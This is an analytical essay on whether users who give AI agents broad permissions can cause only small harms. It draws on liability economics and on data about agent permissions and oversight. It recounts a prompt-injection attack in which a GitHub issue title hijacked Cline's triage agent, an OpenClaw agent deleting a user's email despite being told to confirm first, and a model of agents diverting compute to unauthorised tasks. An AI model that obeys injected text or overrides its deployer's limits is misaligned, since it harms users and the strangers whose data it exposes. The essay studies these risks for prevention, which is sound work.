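# Whether the people who give AI agents the most freedom have the least power to do harm with them

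## The argument that reckless users of AI agents can do little damage

An AI agent is an AI model with tools for acting, such as running code, sending messages or spending money. Its deployer is the person or organisation that starts it and sets its permissions. Some deployers review each step before the agent takes it, while permissive deployers let an agent work through their email and files for hours with few approvals, limits or checks.

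People often argue that those who give AI agents the most freedom are mostly hobbyists and small startups. These users have no valuable accounts, little capital and almost no infrastructure, so when their agents go wrong, the damage is small. Banks and hospitals, where a bad command could hurt many people, are stricter about what they let software do.

If this argument is right, and deployers who give agents a lot of freedom rarely also give them dangerous access, serious accidents will not happen until careful organisations loosen their controls. In the meantime, everyone can learn from hobbyists' mishaps. If the argument is wrong, serious accidents will happen sooner, and some will be caused by people with no security department to catch the problem.

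### How an agent gets its power to act

A language model by itself only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer wraps the model in a program that gives it a list of tools. The model writes a request, such as a command to delete a file. The program carries out the request and returns the result to the model as more text, and the model writes the next request. This loop can run for minutes or for days. The model can therefore reach exactly what the program can reach, and the deployer decides how much that is, sometimes by keeping the default settings.

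An agent's access is everything it can read, change, spend or publish through its accounts and tools. Some access comes with the machine. An agent running on a laptop under its owner's login can usually open whatever the owner can. The rest comes from credentials. A deployer may sign the agent in to an email account or give it an API key, a secret string that lets software use a paid or private service in the key owner's name and at their expense. A crypto wallet is a program or device that holds the secret keys to someone's cryptocurrency. Software that can use those keys can send the money, and usually no bank can reverse the payment.

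Some of what an agent can reach may belong to someone other than its user. An employee's laptop gives access to the employer's files, and a freelance web developer has the passwords to clients' sites. A person with very little money can have a lot of this entrusted access.

Deployers can limit the danger by turning off the auto-approve setting, so that the program waits for a person's permission before running a command. They can also isolate the agent by running it on a separate machine or with separate accounts, so that it cannot reach their own data. Isolation helps even when nobody is watching, but it mainly protects the deployer, because an agent on an isolated machine with an internet connection can still send messages to strangers.

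Both precautions matter more because of prompt injection, in which an agent reads text from an outsider and wrongly treats it as an instruction. Emails, web pages and the deployer's orders all reach the model as text, and the model can't reliably tell an order from a sentence that looks like one. The security news site Krebs on Security (2026) repeats a rule of thumb from the programmer Simon Willison: if an agent can see private data, reads content from untrusted sources and can communicate with the outside world, an attacker can trick it into sending the private data out. A personal assistant generally has to do all three to be useful.

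### OpenClaw

Many of the incidents of 2026 involve OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger built it as a weekend project and released it in November 2025. It began as a relay for WhatsApp messages and then became Clawdbot, a pun on Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Anthropic's lawyers objected, so he renamed it Moltbot in late January 2026 and then OpenClaw three days later, on 30 January. In the announcement of the final name, Steinberger reported more than 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, where users star projects they like, and 2 million visitors in one week. He also reminded users that nobody in the industry had solved prompt injection.

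OpenClaw runs on the deployer's own computer or a rented server and receives instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It uses a language model of the deployer's choice, often a paid one that it reaches with an API key. By default, a timer starts the agent every half hour, so it can act even when nobody has messaged it. One early user put $20 into a model account at bedtime and found it empty in the morning. Every half hour, the agent had sent its long conversation history to an expensive model to check whether it was daytime, at about 75 cents a time.

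Early users called the program "AI with hands", as Scientific American's *OpenClaw* reported. They connected it to their email, calendars and web accounts, and some let it spend money. *Agents Unleashed*, an early account from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, describes hobbyists buying Apple's small Mac Mini computers until they sold out, because they wanted a separate machine for the agent. This is some evidence that reckless users can do little damage, since these users were hobbyists and a fair number of them isolated the agent.

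However, users have a reason to give their agents more access. According to Krebs on Security, OpenClaw is most useful when "it has complete access to your digital life". In *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally*, the project's community manager, Rudolph (2026), shows how access grows. A parent first has the agent watch one inbox for emails from the children's school. Later a brother messages to ask which iPad the family bought for their father, and the agent finds the receipt in the parent's email and answers him. By then it can read the email and write to relatives in the parent's name. Since August 2026, the installer has also started from whatever is already on the computer, including AI subscriptions and API keys, so a newcomer's agent may begin with credentials obtained for another purpose.

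The default settings are permissive. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, a page of its documentation, lists five modes for commands on the deployer's machine:

- block every command;
- run only the commands on an approved list;
- ask a person about anything that is not on the list;
- pass unlisted commands to an automatic reviewer, which can refer them to a person;
- run everything without the ordinary prompts.

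In November 2026, OpenClaw's default on an ordinary machine was still to run everything without asking, which its documentation labels "YOLO mode". In the security guide, the developers defend this as a deliberate choice for a single trusted user, "not a vulnerability by itself", though they also advise starting with the smallest access that works and widening it slowly. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* describes a walled-off environment where the agent's tools can run, to limit the damage from a bad command, but an OpenClaw comparison page confirms that this is off unless the deployer turns it on.

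Anyone who installs OpenClaw and keeps the default settings is a permissive deployer, whether that person is a student with little that an agent could damage or an engineer with access to a company's servers. James Wilson, an editor at the security news show Risky Business, told Krebs on Security that he would run such an agent only in a virtual machine with strict network rules, but that "a lot of people are just spinning this up on their laptop".

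The user base has also widened. In July 2026 the newly founded OpenClaw Foundation wrote in an announcement that many users had never written code before. It also named Siemens and Dassault Systèmes among the companies building on a version that the chipmaker NVIDIA packages with its own security layer. The foundation reported 4.5 million new "claws" a week, which would add up to more than a hundred million within six months, so the figure presumably counts downloads or installations and does not show how many people use the program.

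### The premises

The reassurance circulates more as a mood than as a worked-out position. In January 2026 people joked about OpenClaw users who bought a 600-dollar computer so that an agent could answer their two emails a week, and one reply was that these users were being clever, since they were learning while the stakes were zero. Written out, the argument goes like this:

1. The most permissive deployers are mostly hobbyists and small startups.
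2. Hobbyists and small startups hold little valuable access.
3. An agent can do no more harm than its deployer's access allows.

Therefore the recklessness of permissive deployers causes only small harms.

Premise 1 rests on the assumption that people with more at stake take more care. Without it, the premise might only describe who happened to give agents this much freedom first. If the assumption is true, a hobbyist whose project turns into a business with customers and money in the bank will tighten the agent's permissions, and the pattern will last. If it is false, the pattern could disappear as soon as larger firms get interested.

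However, "at stake" can refer to two kinds of harm. If the parent's agent, which watches the inbox for school emails, deletes a term's worth of them, the parent misses the homework and the school trip. This is own loss, the part of a harm that falls on the deployer. If the agent instead sends the class contact list to a stranger, the other families bear most of the harm, and their part is outside harm. The parent has an obvious reason to guard against the deletion but weaker reasons to guard against the leak: conscience, embarrassment and whatever the law might make the parent pay. The law does less to deter someone who is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay in full for the harm they cause. The assumption behind premise 1 is therefore most plausible for own loss, but the conclusion is supposed to cover outside harm as well.

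Even if careless deployers "mostly" have little access, as premise 1 states, the few exceptions can account for most of the expected harm. Suppose 90 hobbyists each run an agent with a one-in-ten chance of a serious accident in a given year, and each accident costs 1,000 dollars. Their expected harm is 90 × 0.1 × 1,000, or 9,000 dollars a year. One equally careless deployer whose agent can do a million dollars' worth of damage adds 0.1 × 1,000,000, or 100,000 dollars. Premise 1 is still true by any ordinary standard, since 90 of the 91 careless deployers have little access, but the one exception accounts for more than nine tenths of the expected harm. The numbers are invented, but the effect appears whenever a few careless deployers have vastly more access than the rest.

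The same point can be put more generally. Let *p* be the chance that a deployer's agent causes a serious accident in a year, and *H* the size of the harm if it does. Across all deployers,

average of (*p* × *H*) = (average *p*) × (average *H*) + covariance of *p* and *H*.

The covariance measures whether high risk and high potential harm go together. If the two are unrelated, it is zero, and the expected harm is the product of their averages. To argue that reckless users can do little damage is to claim that the covariance is negative enough to cancel most of that product. Evidence that the typical permissive deployer is a hobbyist is not enough to establish this, because the covariance also depends on how many exceptions there are and how much their agents can reach.

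Premise 2 is an empirical claim, and it is most likely to fail for entrusted access, because a startup with no money can still hold its customers' data. Premise 3 is plausible, since an agent without the bank login cannot simply empty the account, and the advice to start with the smallest access that works relies on this. But the premise assumes that an agent's access stays the same after it starts. Someone with a credit card can rent a great deal of computing power in an afternoon, and an agent with the right API key can rent it without them. Some harms to strangers, such as a flood of messages or a defamatory article, may also need little more than an internet connection.

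### Mistakes, takeovers and deliberate misuse

An agent can do harm through its own mistake. In February 2026, as Krebs on Security recounts, Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's "superintelligence" lab, told her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her email in bulk anyway. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. Her instruction was only more text for the model to read, whereas the program around the model enforces an approval setting and can refuse to carry out a command. The harm fits the argument that reckless users can do little damage fairly well, since Yue described losing her own messages. She is a weaker example of the reckless user, because she has as much professional reason to be careful as almost anyone.

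An outsider can also take over an agent. The developers of Cline, an AI coding assistant, had given an agent the harmless-sounding job of sorting the problem reports that users filed on GitHub, and anyone with a GitHub account could trigger it by filing one. On 28 January 2026 an attacker filed a report whose title contained an instruction to install a package. After exploiting several more weaknesses, the attacker got a malicious package into an official Cline update, which installed OpenClaw on thousands of computers, with full system access and without their owners' consent. Takeovers also complicate premise 2, because the attacker then decides what access is valuable. An attacker may have a use for an old laptop or a half-forgotten API key that a hobbyist considers worthless.

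The argument concerns people who are careless with agents they mean to use innocently. Deliberate misuse is a serious but separate problem, because how much power careless users have does not affect what a criminal can do. Amazon's cloud division, for example, described a Russian-speaking hacker of apparently low skill who used several commercial AI services to break into more than 600 FortiGate security appliances in at least 55 countries within five weeks. The Cline case still counts, although the attacker meant harm, because the agent belonged to developers who only wanted their problem reports sorted.

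## Why having more to lose makes people careful, and when it does not

The pattern in premise 1 will last only if people with more at stake take more care with their agents. There is a good case that organisations, at least, do.

### Trust that a system has to earn

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that organisations do not let a system make consequential decisions until it has worked reliably on tasks where mistakes matter less, and that a system without common sense will fail at those tasks. They imagine a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips, its owners shut it down and redesign it, and it never gets a more important job.

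Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that risky fields adopt new methods slowly. They listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most still rely on decades-old statistical techniques. A major reason is safety, since complex models are harder to test. On this account, hobbyists try new agents first and hospitals adopt them last, after the worst faults have been found.

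One of the paper's own examples is less comforting. A sepsis prediction tool from the health software company Epic looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Hospitals were using it even though they have a great deal at stake.

Narayanan and Kapoor also explain when high stakes fail to make people careful. American garment factories neglected fire safety, and meatpackers and steamboat companies ran comparable risks, because other people suffered the consequences of accidents. The companies stopped competing to cut corners once regulation made them bear those consequences themselves. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, pulled ahead of Cruise and Uber, which took more risks. But Cruise fell behind in large part because it lost its licence, which means a regulator had made the company suffer a loss for endangering strangers.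 People don't need a licence to run OpenClaw, so a regulator can't penalize them in this way.

The essay allows that a "relatively inconspicuous deployer" might cause a catastrophe, for instance if an agent escaped and copied itself, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider this risk speculative. Their argument also describes organisations, so it misses a more ordinary case. A person at home can give a new agent full access to their email within an hour of hearing about it, with no trial period and no colleague to object.

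### What a deployer with few assets stands to lose

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how people behave when they could not pay for the harm they might cause. Suppose a deployer has assets *A* and runs an agent that could do harm *H* to other people. The deployer can take care at a cost of *x*, which lowers the chance of an accident, *p*(*x*). The total cost to everyone is

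*x* + *p*(*x*) × *H*,

the cost of care plus the expected harm. The efficient amount of care is the amount that makes this sum smallest.

Under strict liability, the deployer owes compensation for any harm the agent causes, however careful they were. A court cannot collect more than the deployer owns, though, so the deployer pays the smaller of *A* and *H*. A self-interested deployer therefore minimises

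*x* + *p*(*x*) × min(*A*, *H*).

If *A* is at least as large as *H*, the two sums are identical and the deployer takes efficient care. If *A* is smaller, the deployer takes too little care. In Shavell's example, an injurer with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. The further *A* falls below *H*, the less care the deployer takes, and a deployer with few enough assets takes none.

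Suppose a deployer can put $5,000 worth of effort a year into reviewing what its agent does, which cuts the yearly chance of an accident from 5% to 1%. An accident would do $1,000,000 of harm to other people, so the effort prevents 0.04 × $1,000,000 = $40,000 of expected harm, eight times what it costs. But the deployer can lose only its own assets, *A*, so it saves only 0.04 × *A*. It will make the effort only if that exceeds $5,000, which requires more than $125,000 in assets. A startup with $60,000 in the bank would save only $2,400, so it would not make the effort.

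The result is slightly better under a negligence rule, where the deployer owes compensation only if they took less care than the law requires. Being careful now removes the liability instead of making it less likely, so it saves 0.05 × *A*, and the threshold falls to $100,000. Shavell proves that this holds generally. People take efficient care if their assets exceed a certain level, which is lower than the possible harm, and otherwise act as they would under strict liability.

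If the worst the agent can do is lose the deployer's own $10,000, care still costs $5,000 but saves only 0.04 × $10,000 = $400. Skipping it is sensible, and nobody else suffers. People who say that reckless users can do little damage have this kind of hobbyist in mind.

If the same hobbyist has a database of customer records, the agent could use it to do $1,000,000 of harm to strangers. The hobbyist's incentives stay the same, because $10,000 is still the most they can lose and care still saves them $400. They remain just as careless, but the expected harm is a hundred times larger. The table shows the results under strict liability.

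| Deployer's assets | Possible harm | Yearly saving to the deployer from care | Takes care? | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $10,000 | $400 | No | $500 |
| $10,000 | $1,000,000 | $400 | No | $50,000 |
| $60,000 | $1,000,000 | $2,400 | No | $50,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $20,000 | Yes | $10,000 |

Shavell's model therefore supports premise 1 but not the conclusion. In the model, people with few assets take little care, whether the possible harm is small or enormous. The harm stays small only if something else limits it, and in the argument about reckless users that limit is the agent's access. The conclusion then depends on premise 2, that these deployers hold little valuable access, and on premise 3, that their agents can do no more harm than the access allows.

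A shortage of assets also affects whether people start a risky activity. Shavell describes an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, because it could never lose more than that $100 million. The hobbyist with the customer records bears about $500 of an expected harm of $50,000, so they will run the agent if it is worth $501 a year to them.

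### People with little money who take more care

Someone who dreads losing their savings may do more to protect them than the expected loss justifies. Shavell notes that risk-averse people who could only just pay for the harm they cause would presumably take more than the efficient amount of care.

His model also treats care as effort, which leaves the deployer's assets untouched. If care costs money, it reduces what a court can take later. Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, build on work by Beard (1990) to show that this effect subsidizes care. If an accident happens, the injurer would have lost the dollar spent on care anyway, so that dollar costs them only 1 − *p*(*x*) dollars, where *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident at care level *x*. Injurers with moderate assets may therefore take too much care, although the poorest still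 take too little.

The subsidy is probably small for agents, because it is large only when accidents are likely. If the $5,000 in the example is cash, a careful deployer pays it and then has a 1% chance of losing the remaining *A* − $5,000, so the threshold under strict liability falls only from $125,000 to $123,750.

The kind of precaution the deployer is considering matters more. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest (2004), in *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?*, distinguish precautions that make accidents rarer from those that make accidents smaller. They find that injurers overdo only the first kind, and that injurers who can only make accidents smaller take no precautions when their assets are below a certain level.

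Suppose the deployer in the example spends the $5,000 on narrowing the agent's permissions. Accidents remain as likely as before, at 5% a year, but each now does $200,000 of harm instead of $1,000,000. The expected saving to society is again $40,000. Yet a deployer with $150,000 would lose everything in an accident with or without the precaution, so it is worth nothing to them. It saves money only for deployers whose assets, *A*, exceed $300,000, because taking it has an expected cost of $5,000 + 0.05 × $200,000 = $15,000, while skipping it has an expected cost of 0.05 × *A*.

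This is a problem for premise 2. Narrow permissions and spending caps would keep a hobbyist's access small, but the threat of liability gives people with few assets hardly any reason to use them. They may still take precautions to protect their own belongings, as the early OpenClaw users did when they bought separate computers, but that does not protect a client whose password is stored on the separate computer.

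### Deployers who never have to pay

A deployer can also escape liability by staying anonymous, like the one whose agent published an attack on a volunteer maintainer of the software library matplotlib. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, treat this as a separate problem from poverty. A lack of assets caps what an injurer pays, whereas a chance of escaping cuts the expected payment for every accident by the same proportion.

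Suppose a deployer could easily pay the $1,000,000, but the victims would identify them only with probability *a*. Care then saves the deployer *a* × $40,000 on average, so it is worth its $5,000 cost only if *a* is greater than one in eight. Limited wealth and the chance of escaping identification can also combine. A deployer with $200,000 would take care if they were certain to be identified, because it would save them $8,000. With an even chance of escaping, care would save them only $4,000, which is less than it costs, so they would not take it.

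Better records of who runs which agent would make a rich deployer who is hard to trace more careful, because that deployer gains something from every reduction in harm. The records would do little to change the behavior of a deployer who has nothing to lose.

Victims may also decide that a deployer they can identify is not worth suing. In Miceli and Segerson's model, nobody sues an injurer whose assets would not cover both sides' legal costs, and such injurers take no care. Many hobbyists presumably fall into this group.

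Even in court, the negligence rule may work less well than Shavell's model implies. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan point out that a negligent injurer can avoid paying by showing that the accident would have happened anyway. In the worked example, one accident in five would happen even with proper care. If careless deployers do not pay for those accidents, care again saves them 0.04 × *A*, and the threshold returns from $100,000 to $125,000.

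It is also unclear how often courts would find deployers negligent. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) explains that under English law the victim must show that the harm was foreseeable, which is difficult when an agent does something its user never expected but should get easier as the risks become better known. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that published incidents already put deployers on notice that agents may exceed their instructions and do things that nobody can undo.

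Reasonable care might include the precautions that *Acting with AI* (2026) recommends developers build into agents: isolated environments, spending caps, previews of the agent's next action and explicit approvals. A user who has a proper way to review the agent's actions and knowingly switches it to autonomous mode may then bear more of the blame. That reasoning would be hard to apply to OpenClaw, which runs every command without asking by default, because many users never chose that setting.

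In the European Union, strict liability for defective AI systems will fall on producers. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), member states have until December 2026 to adopt a revised Product Liability Directive that covers defective software, including AI systems. The European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate directive on AI liability.

### What firms do

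Most of this is theory, and there is much less evidence on how firms behave when they could not pay for their accidents. Miceli and Segerson, citing a 1990 study by Ringleb and Wiggins, say that firms may organise themselves to shield their assets from liability. If this is common, it weakens the argument about reckless users. A firm with a dangerous project has the most to gain from putting it in a subsidiary that owns almost nothing, so the projects that could do the most harm could tend to be in firms with few assets.

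There is even less evidence about agents. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, reports on a study of 713 AI incidents and 249 lawsuits. Companies that deploy AI barely appear in the study. That could mean these companies cause little harm, or that victims have not yet learned to trace harm to them.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models how much deployers spend on checking their agents' work. In the model, each deployer bears only a share of the harm that unchecked work does to society. Deployers keep checking until the cost of a little more checking equals their share of the harm it would prevent, and as that share approaches zero, they stop checking altogether. The hobbyist with $10,000 who could cause $1,000,000 of harm would bear at most 1% of it.

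Catalini and colleagues partly agree with premise 1. They expect firms to pay for expert checking where failure is expensive for the firm itself, as in healthcare, finance and defence. But they also expect competition to reduce this checking where buyers cannot tell checked work from unchecked work, because careless suppliers can charge less. If they are right, careful firms might become less careful or go out of business.

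*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms whose agents divert computing power from useful work to tasks their owners did not authorise. If every firm spends more on verification, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which partly restores the agents' incentive to divert computing power. Extra verification therefore does not always raise welfare, although a small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can. This result depends on agents that weigh their firm's profits against their own goals, so it has little bearing on a hobbyist whose agent misreads an instruction.

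The employee who runs an agent may also have much less to lose than the firm. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who chooses whether to give a task to AI and how much effort to put into checking the result. Because the worker and the employer have different goals, handing over the task can benefit the worker and harm the employer. A bank may have billions to lose, while the engineer who turns on auto-approve has $20,000 in savings and a deadline to meet. The bank can restrict what its engineers' agents may do, but only if it knows about the agents.

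This is the most serious problem for premise 1, because such an engineer deploys agents carelessly and has been entrusted with a lot of access. By the arithmetic in the previous section, a few people like this can outweigh many hobbyists.

### Requiring assets or insurance

If deployers are careless because they have too little to lose, a government could require them to have more at stake. Shavell (2005) compares two ways of doing this in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*.

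A minimum asset requirement keeps out the people who would take the least care. In Shavell's model, the requirement is worth having if the average person gains less from the activity than the harm expected when nobody takes care. In the worked example, that expected harm is $50,000 a year for an agent that could do $1,000,000 of harm, which is probably more than most hobbyists gain from an agent. If the agent could do only $10,000 of harm, the expected harm is $500 a year, and the requirement might well prevent more good than harm. A sensible rule would therefore depend on what the agent can access.

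But the requirement also excludes some people whose gain exceeds the harm they would cause, so the best requirement in Shavell's model is always lower than the full possible harm. The requirement does not make the people who meet it more careful, either.

Compulsory insurance can give people with little to lose a reason to be careful, provided insurers can observe how careful their customers are. Suppose the startup with $60,000 has to buy $1,000,000 of cover. A fair premium is $50,000 a year if the startup is careless and $10,000 if it is careful. Being careful therefore saves it $40,000 a year, so it will put in the $5,000 of effort that care requires. The hobbyist with $10,000 would have to spend everything they own on even the lower premium. Anyone poorer could not legally run the agent, however useful it was to them.

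If insurers cannot see how careful their customers are, compulsory insurance can make people less careful. Careful and careless customers pay the same premium, and with full cover neither loses anything more in an accident, so nobody has a financial reason to take care. Partial cover has a similar but weaker effect. Even if an accident would still bankrupt a customer, paying the premium leaves them with less to lose. Here Shavell finds that an asset requirement may be the better rule.

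Waiting for people to buy insurance voluntarily is unlikely to work. If Shavell's injurer with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would go towards losses they would never have had to pay without insurance.

Both policies also need someone to enforce them. A state can check whether drivers have insurance because cars have number plates, but anyone can install OpenClaw without telling the authorities. *Delegation Rights* (2026) suggests that providers of high-risk agents might instead have to carry insurance or post a bond before certification. That could work for commercial services, but it would probably be harder to apply to someone running open-source software on a laptop.

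*The Agent Economy* (2026) includes a scheme in which agents post cryptocurrency as collateral for the damage they might do. This would at least give victims something to claim when they cannot find the deployer. But if the collateral is much smaller than the possible harm, an anonymous deployer will still have too little reason to be careful, since they will treat the collateral as the most they can lose.

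Shavell also discusses extending liability to someone with more money who can control the injurer, as the law often does with employers. This approach fits the careless engineer at the bank quite well, but it does not help with a hobbyist who has no employer.

### Whether insurers can judge how careful a deployer is

Many insurers are now trying to avoid covering AI risk. In *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, Lucas (2026) reports that AI exclusions are spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most policyholders have not checked for them. Erin Kenneally told Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it. Kenneally has an interest in the matter, because her company sells underwriters evidence for pricing AI risk.

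Insurance exclusions have the perverse advantage of giving companies more reason to be careful, at least if they know they have lost cover, because more of their own money is at risk. Losing cover changes very little for a deployer with few assets.

Insurers normally set premiums from past claims, but no such history exists yet for AI agents. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) propose estimating losses from an agent's logs instead, by combining what the agent did with what the customer had at risk. In a simulated portfolio, this reduced the average pricing error from about $17,700 to $569 per task.

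They also simulated charging everyone who used the same AI product the same price for insurance. Customers with little at risk overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while some financial firms underpaid by up to $55,000. If that happened in a real market, insurance would make agents cheaper to run where they can do the most damage. Because the customers were invented, the figures are a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

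Xu and colleagues conclude that insurers cannot cover a general-purpose agent, but can cover an agent with a defined role, limited permissions, and logs that they can compare with those of similar agents. An OpenClaw agent that may run any command on its owner's laptop would not qualify until its owner restricted it, and deployers with few assets have the least reason to take that precaution.

Some companies are trying to observe directly how careful people are with their agents. *AI exclusions are spreading* (Insurance Business, 2026) describes Harbor, a San Francisco startup that has raised $10 million to monitor all the agents a company runs, block bad actions before they happen and cover the remaining risk with its own money. If this works, it would meet Shavell's condition for insurance that makes people more careful.

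In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025), who works for an AI insurer, is cautiously optimistic about this kind of insurance. He argues that it reduces harm only when the insurer's monitoring outweighs the carelessness that cover encourages, and that it has the most potential to help with catastrophes that markets do little to prevent. He thinks governments would need to make insurance compulsory to get the full benefit, even for the few large companies that develop the most advanced AI. A hobbyist running an agent on a laptop is far harder to find and monitor than those companies.

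## Who gives agents the most freedom

Premise 1 is that those who give agents the most freedom are mostly hobbyists and small startups. Liability theory gives some reason to expect this, but it also predicts exceptions among employees, who often have access to systems where they could do far more damage than they could pay for. Data on how people use agents provide a rough check on the premise.

### A million actions by AI agents

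Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the most detailed figures. Researchers at the company randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls (requests to use a tool) that customers' agents had made through its API, which lets other people's software use Anthropic's Claude models. Claude read each call in context and scored it from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 meant that there would be no consequences if the action went wrong, and a 10 meant that it could do substantial harm. A low autonomy score meant that the agent was following explicit instructions, and a high score meant that it was working independently.

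The results look reassuring. About 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a rule that a person must approve actions. People seemed to be involved in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Few groups of similar calls had high average scores for both risk and autonomy. Agents that retrieved patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while agents that sent meeting reminders averaged 1.7 for risk and 7.6 for autonomy.

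This roughly fits the argument about reckless users. If autonomy is a proxy for the chance of an accident and risk is a proxy for its size, the more likely accidents seem to be smaller. But some groups combined risk with autonomy. Agents that hid code for stealing API keys inside ordinary-looking features averaged 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy, though Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest actions came from security tests. A more ordinary example, installing bug fixes on live web applications, scored 3.6 for risk and 4.8 for autonomy. The 0.8% of the sample that was irreversible still amounts to about 8,000 actions.

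The figures have several weaknesses. Claude sometimes mistakenly identified human involvement, so Anthropic treats its estimates of human oversight as upper bounds. But customers may also review an agent's work in systems Anthropic cannot see. The researchers counted calls rather than deployers, so an agent that edits files all day counts for far more than one that acts once a week. They also left out groups of actions that only a few customers performed, which could include the exceptions that matter most here. The sample covers a single provider in late 2025 and early 2026, and nearly half of it is software engineering.

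Two other gaps are worse for testing premise 1. The study doesn't break down its results by size of deployer, so it cannot show whether a hospital is stricter with its agents than a student is. It also scores what agents did, which may be much less than what they could have done. An agent that has the password to a company's customer database but only tidies a spreadsheet gets a low risk score, even though it could delete the database.

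### Experienced users

Anthropic can study individual users more closely in Claude Code, its coding agent, because it can follow their sessions from start to finish. When the researchers collected their data, the program asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve about 20% of the time, while those with 750 sessions used it over 40% of the time.

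The comparison covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users were probably not weekend hobbyists. Many were presumably professional developers, who are more likely than beginners to have an employer's code or a client's passwords on their machines. If so, the people with more access were giving their agents more freedom, which is the opposite of what premise 1 suggests.

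Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the stretch of work between an instruction and the agent's next stop.) Anthropic concludes that they had switched from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something went wrong. That is plausible, and it means their use of auto-approve makes them look more careless than they were. However, the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). Someone who watches for mistakes can correct a long task, but a command that deletes a folder may finish before they have read it.

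Harder work also gets less supervision, probably because people don't want to approve thousands of steps one at a time. On the API, people were involved in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% of calls for complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

One detail in the study favours premise 1. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns in Claude Code nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes to over 45, then shortened somewhat. Anthropic suggests that people may have returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined tasks at work. In that case, the same person gives an agent more freedom at home than at work. But the number of users also doubled between January and mid-February, and the newcomers alone could account for the shorter turns.

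### Permission settings and defaults

The cybersecurity company UpGuard (2026) analysed more than 18,000 Claude configuration files from public GitHub repositories and found that one in five developers let agents take high-risk actions without human oversight. Some of these permissions accumulate almost by accident. UpGuard explains that when a user keeps allowing similar commands, Claude may ask for permission to run any Python script or fetch any web address from then on.

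Developers do not usually publish these settings files, so the ones who did may be less careful than average. Public repositories also leave out most corporate code. The files do not show how much their owners have at stake, so counting them cannot show whether a bank's developers grant fewer permissions than a student does.

Until August 2026, people had to choose to give up approvals in Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Users approved 97% of the permission requests they did receive. On 14 August, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

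Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode that replaces the person with an automatic check. The program allows harmless actions, such as reading files, as well as edits inside the project's folder. It sends the rest, including most typed commands and web requests, to a second AI model, the classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but none of the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. A quick first pass flags anything suspicious, and a slower second pass reconsiders it. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent has to look for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user.

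Enthusiasts used to have to look for the setting that lets an agent run without approvals. Under the new default, a person who has never thought about permissions gets an agent that mostly works without asking. Some employers have made the choice for their staff, including Garner Health, which turned auto mode on by default for all 550 employees. The self-driving company Nuro uses auto mode for research agents that work overnight.

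Anthropic did treat its largest customers differently, making auto mode optional at first on the Enterprise plan to give administrators time to review it. According to Anthropic's documentation, an organisation can also turn it off. This modestly supports premise 1, since a hobbyist has no administrator. But Anthropic planned to make auto mode the default for Enterprise customers too, and in October it promised to email their administrators before the change.

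An agent in auto mode may also be safer than one whose owner approves everything by habit. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers also became less attentive, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

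These testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so Shavell's model would predict that they took little care. Someone watching an agent work near their company's live database probably reads more closely. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleted rows in a live database, occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have chosen it to suit the task, which weakens this comparison.

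If approvals catch so little, a large share of deployers other than hobbyists are clicking "yes" without reading, even though their settings look careful. The difference between them and hobbyists may then be smaller than premise 1 suggests.

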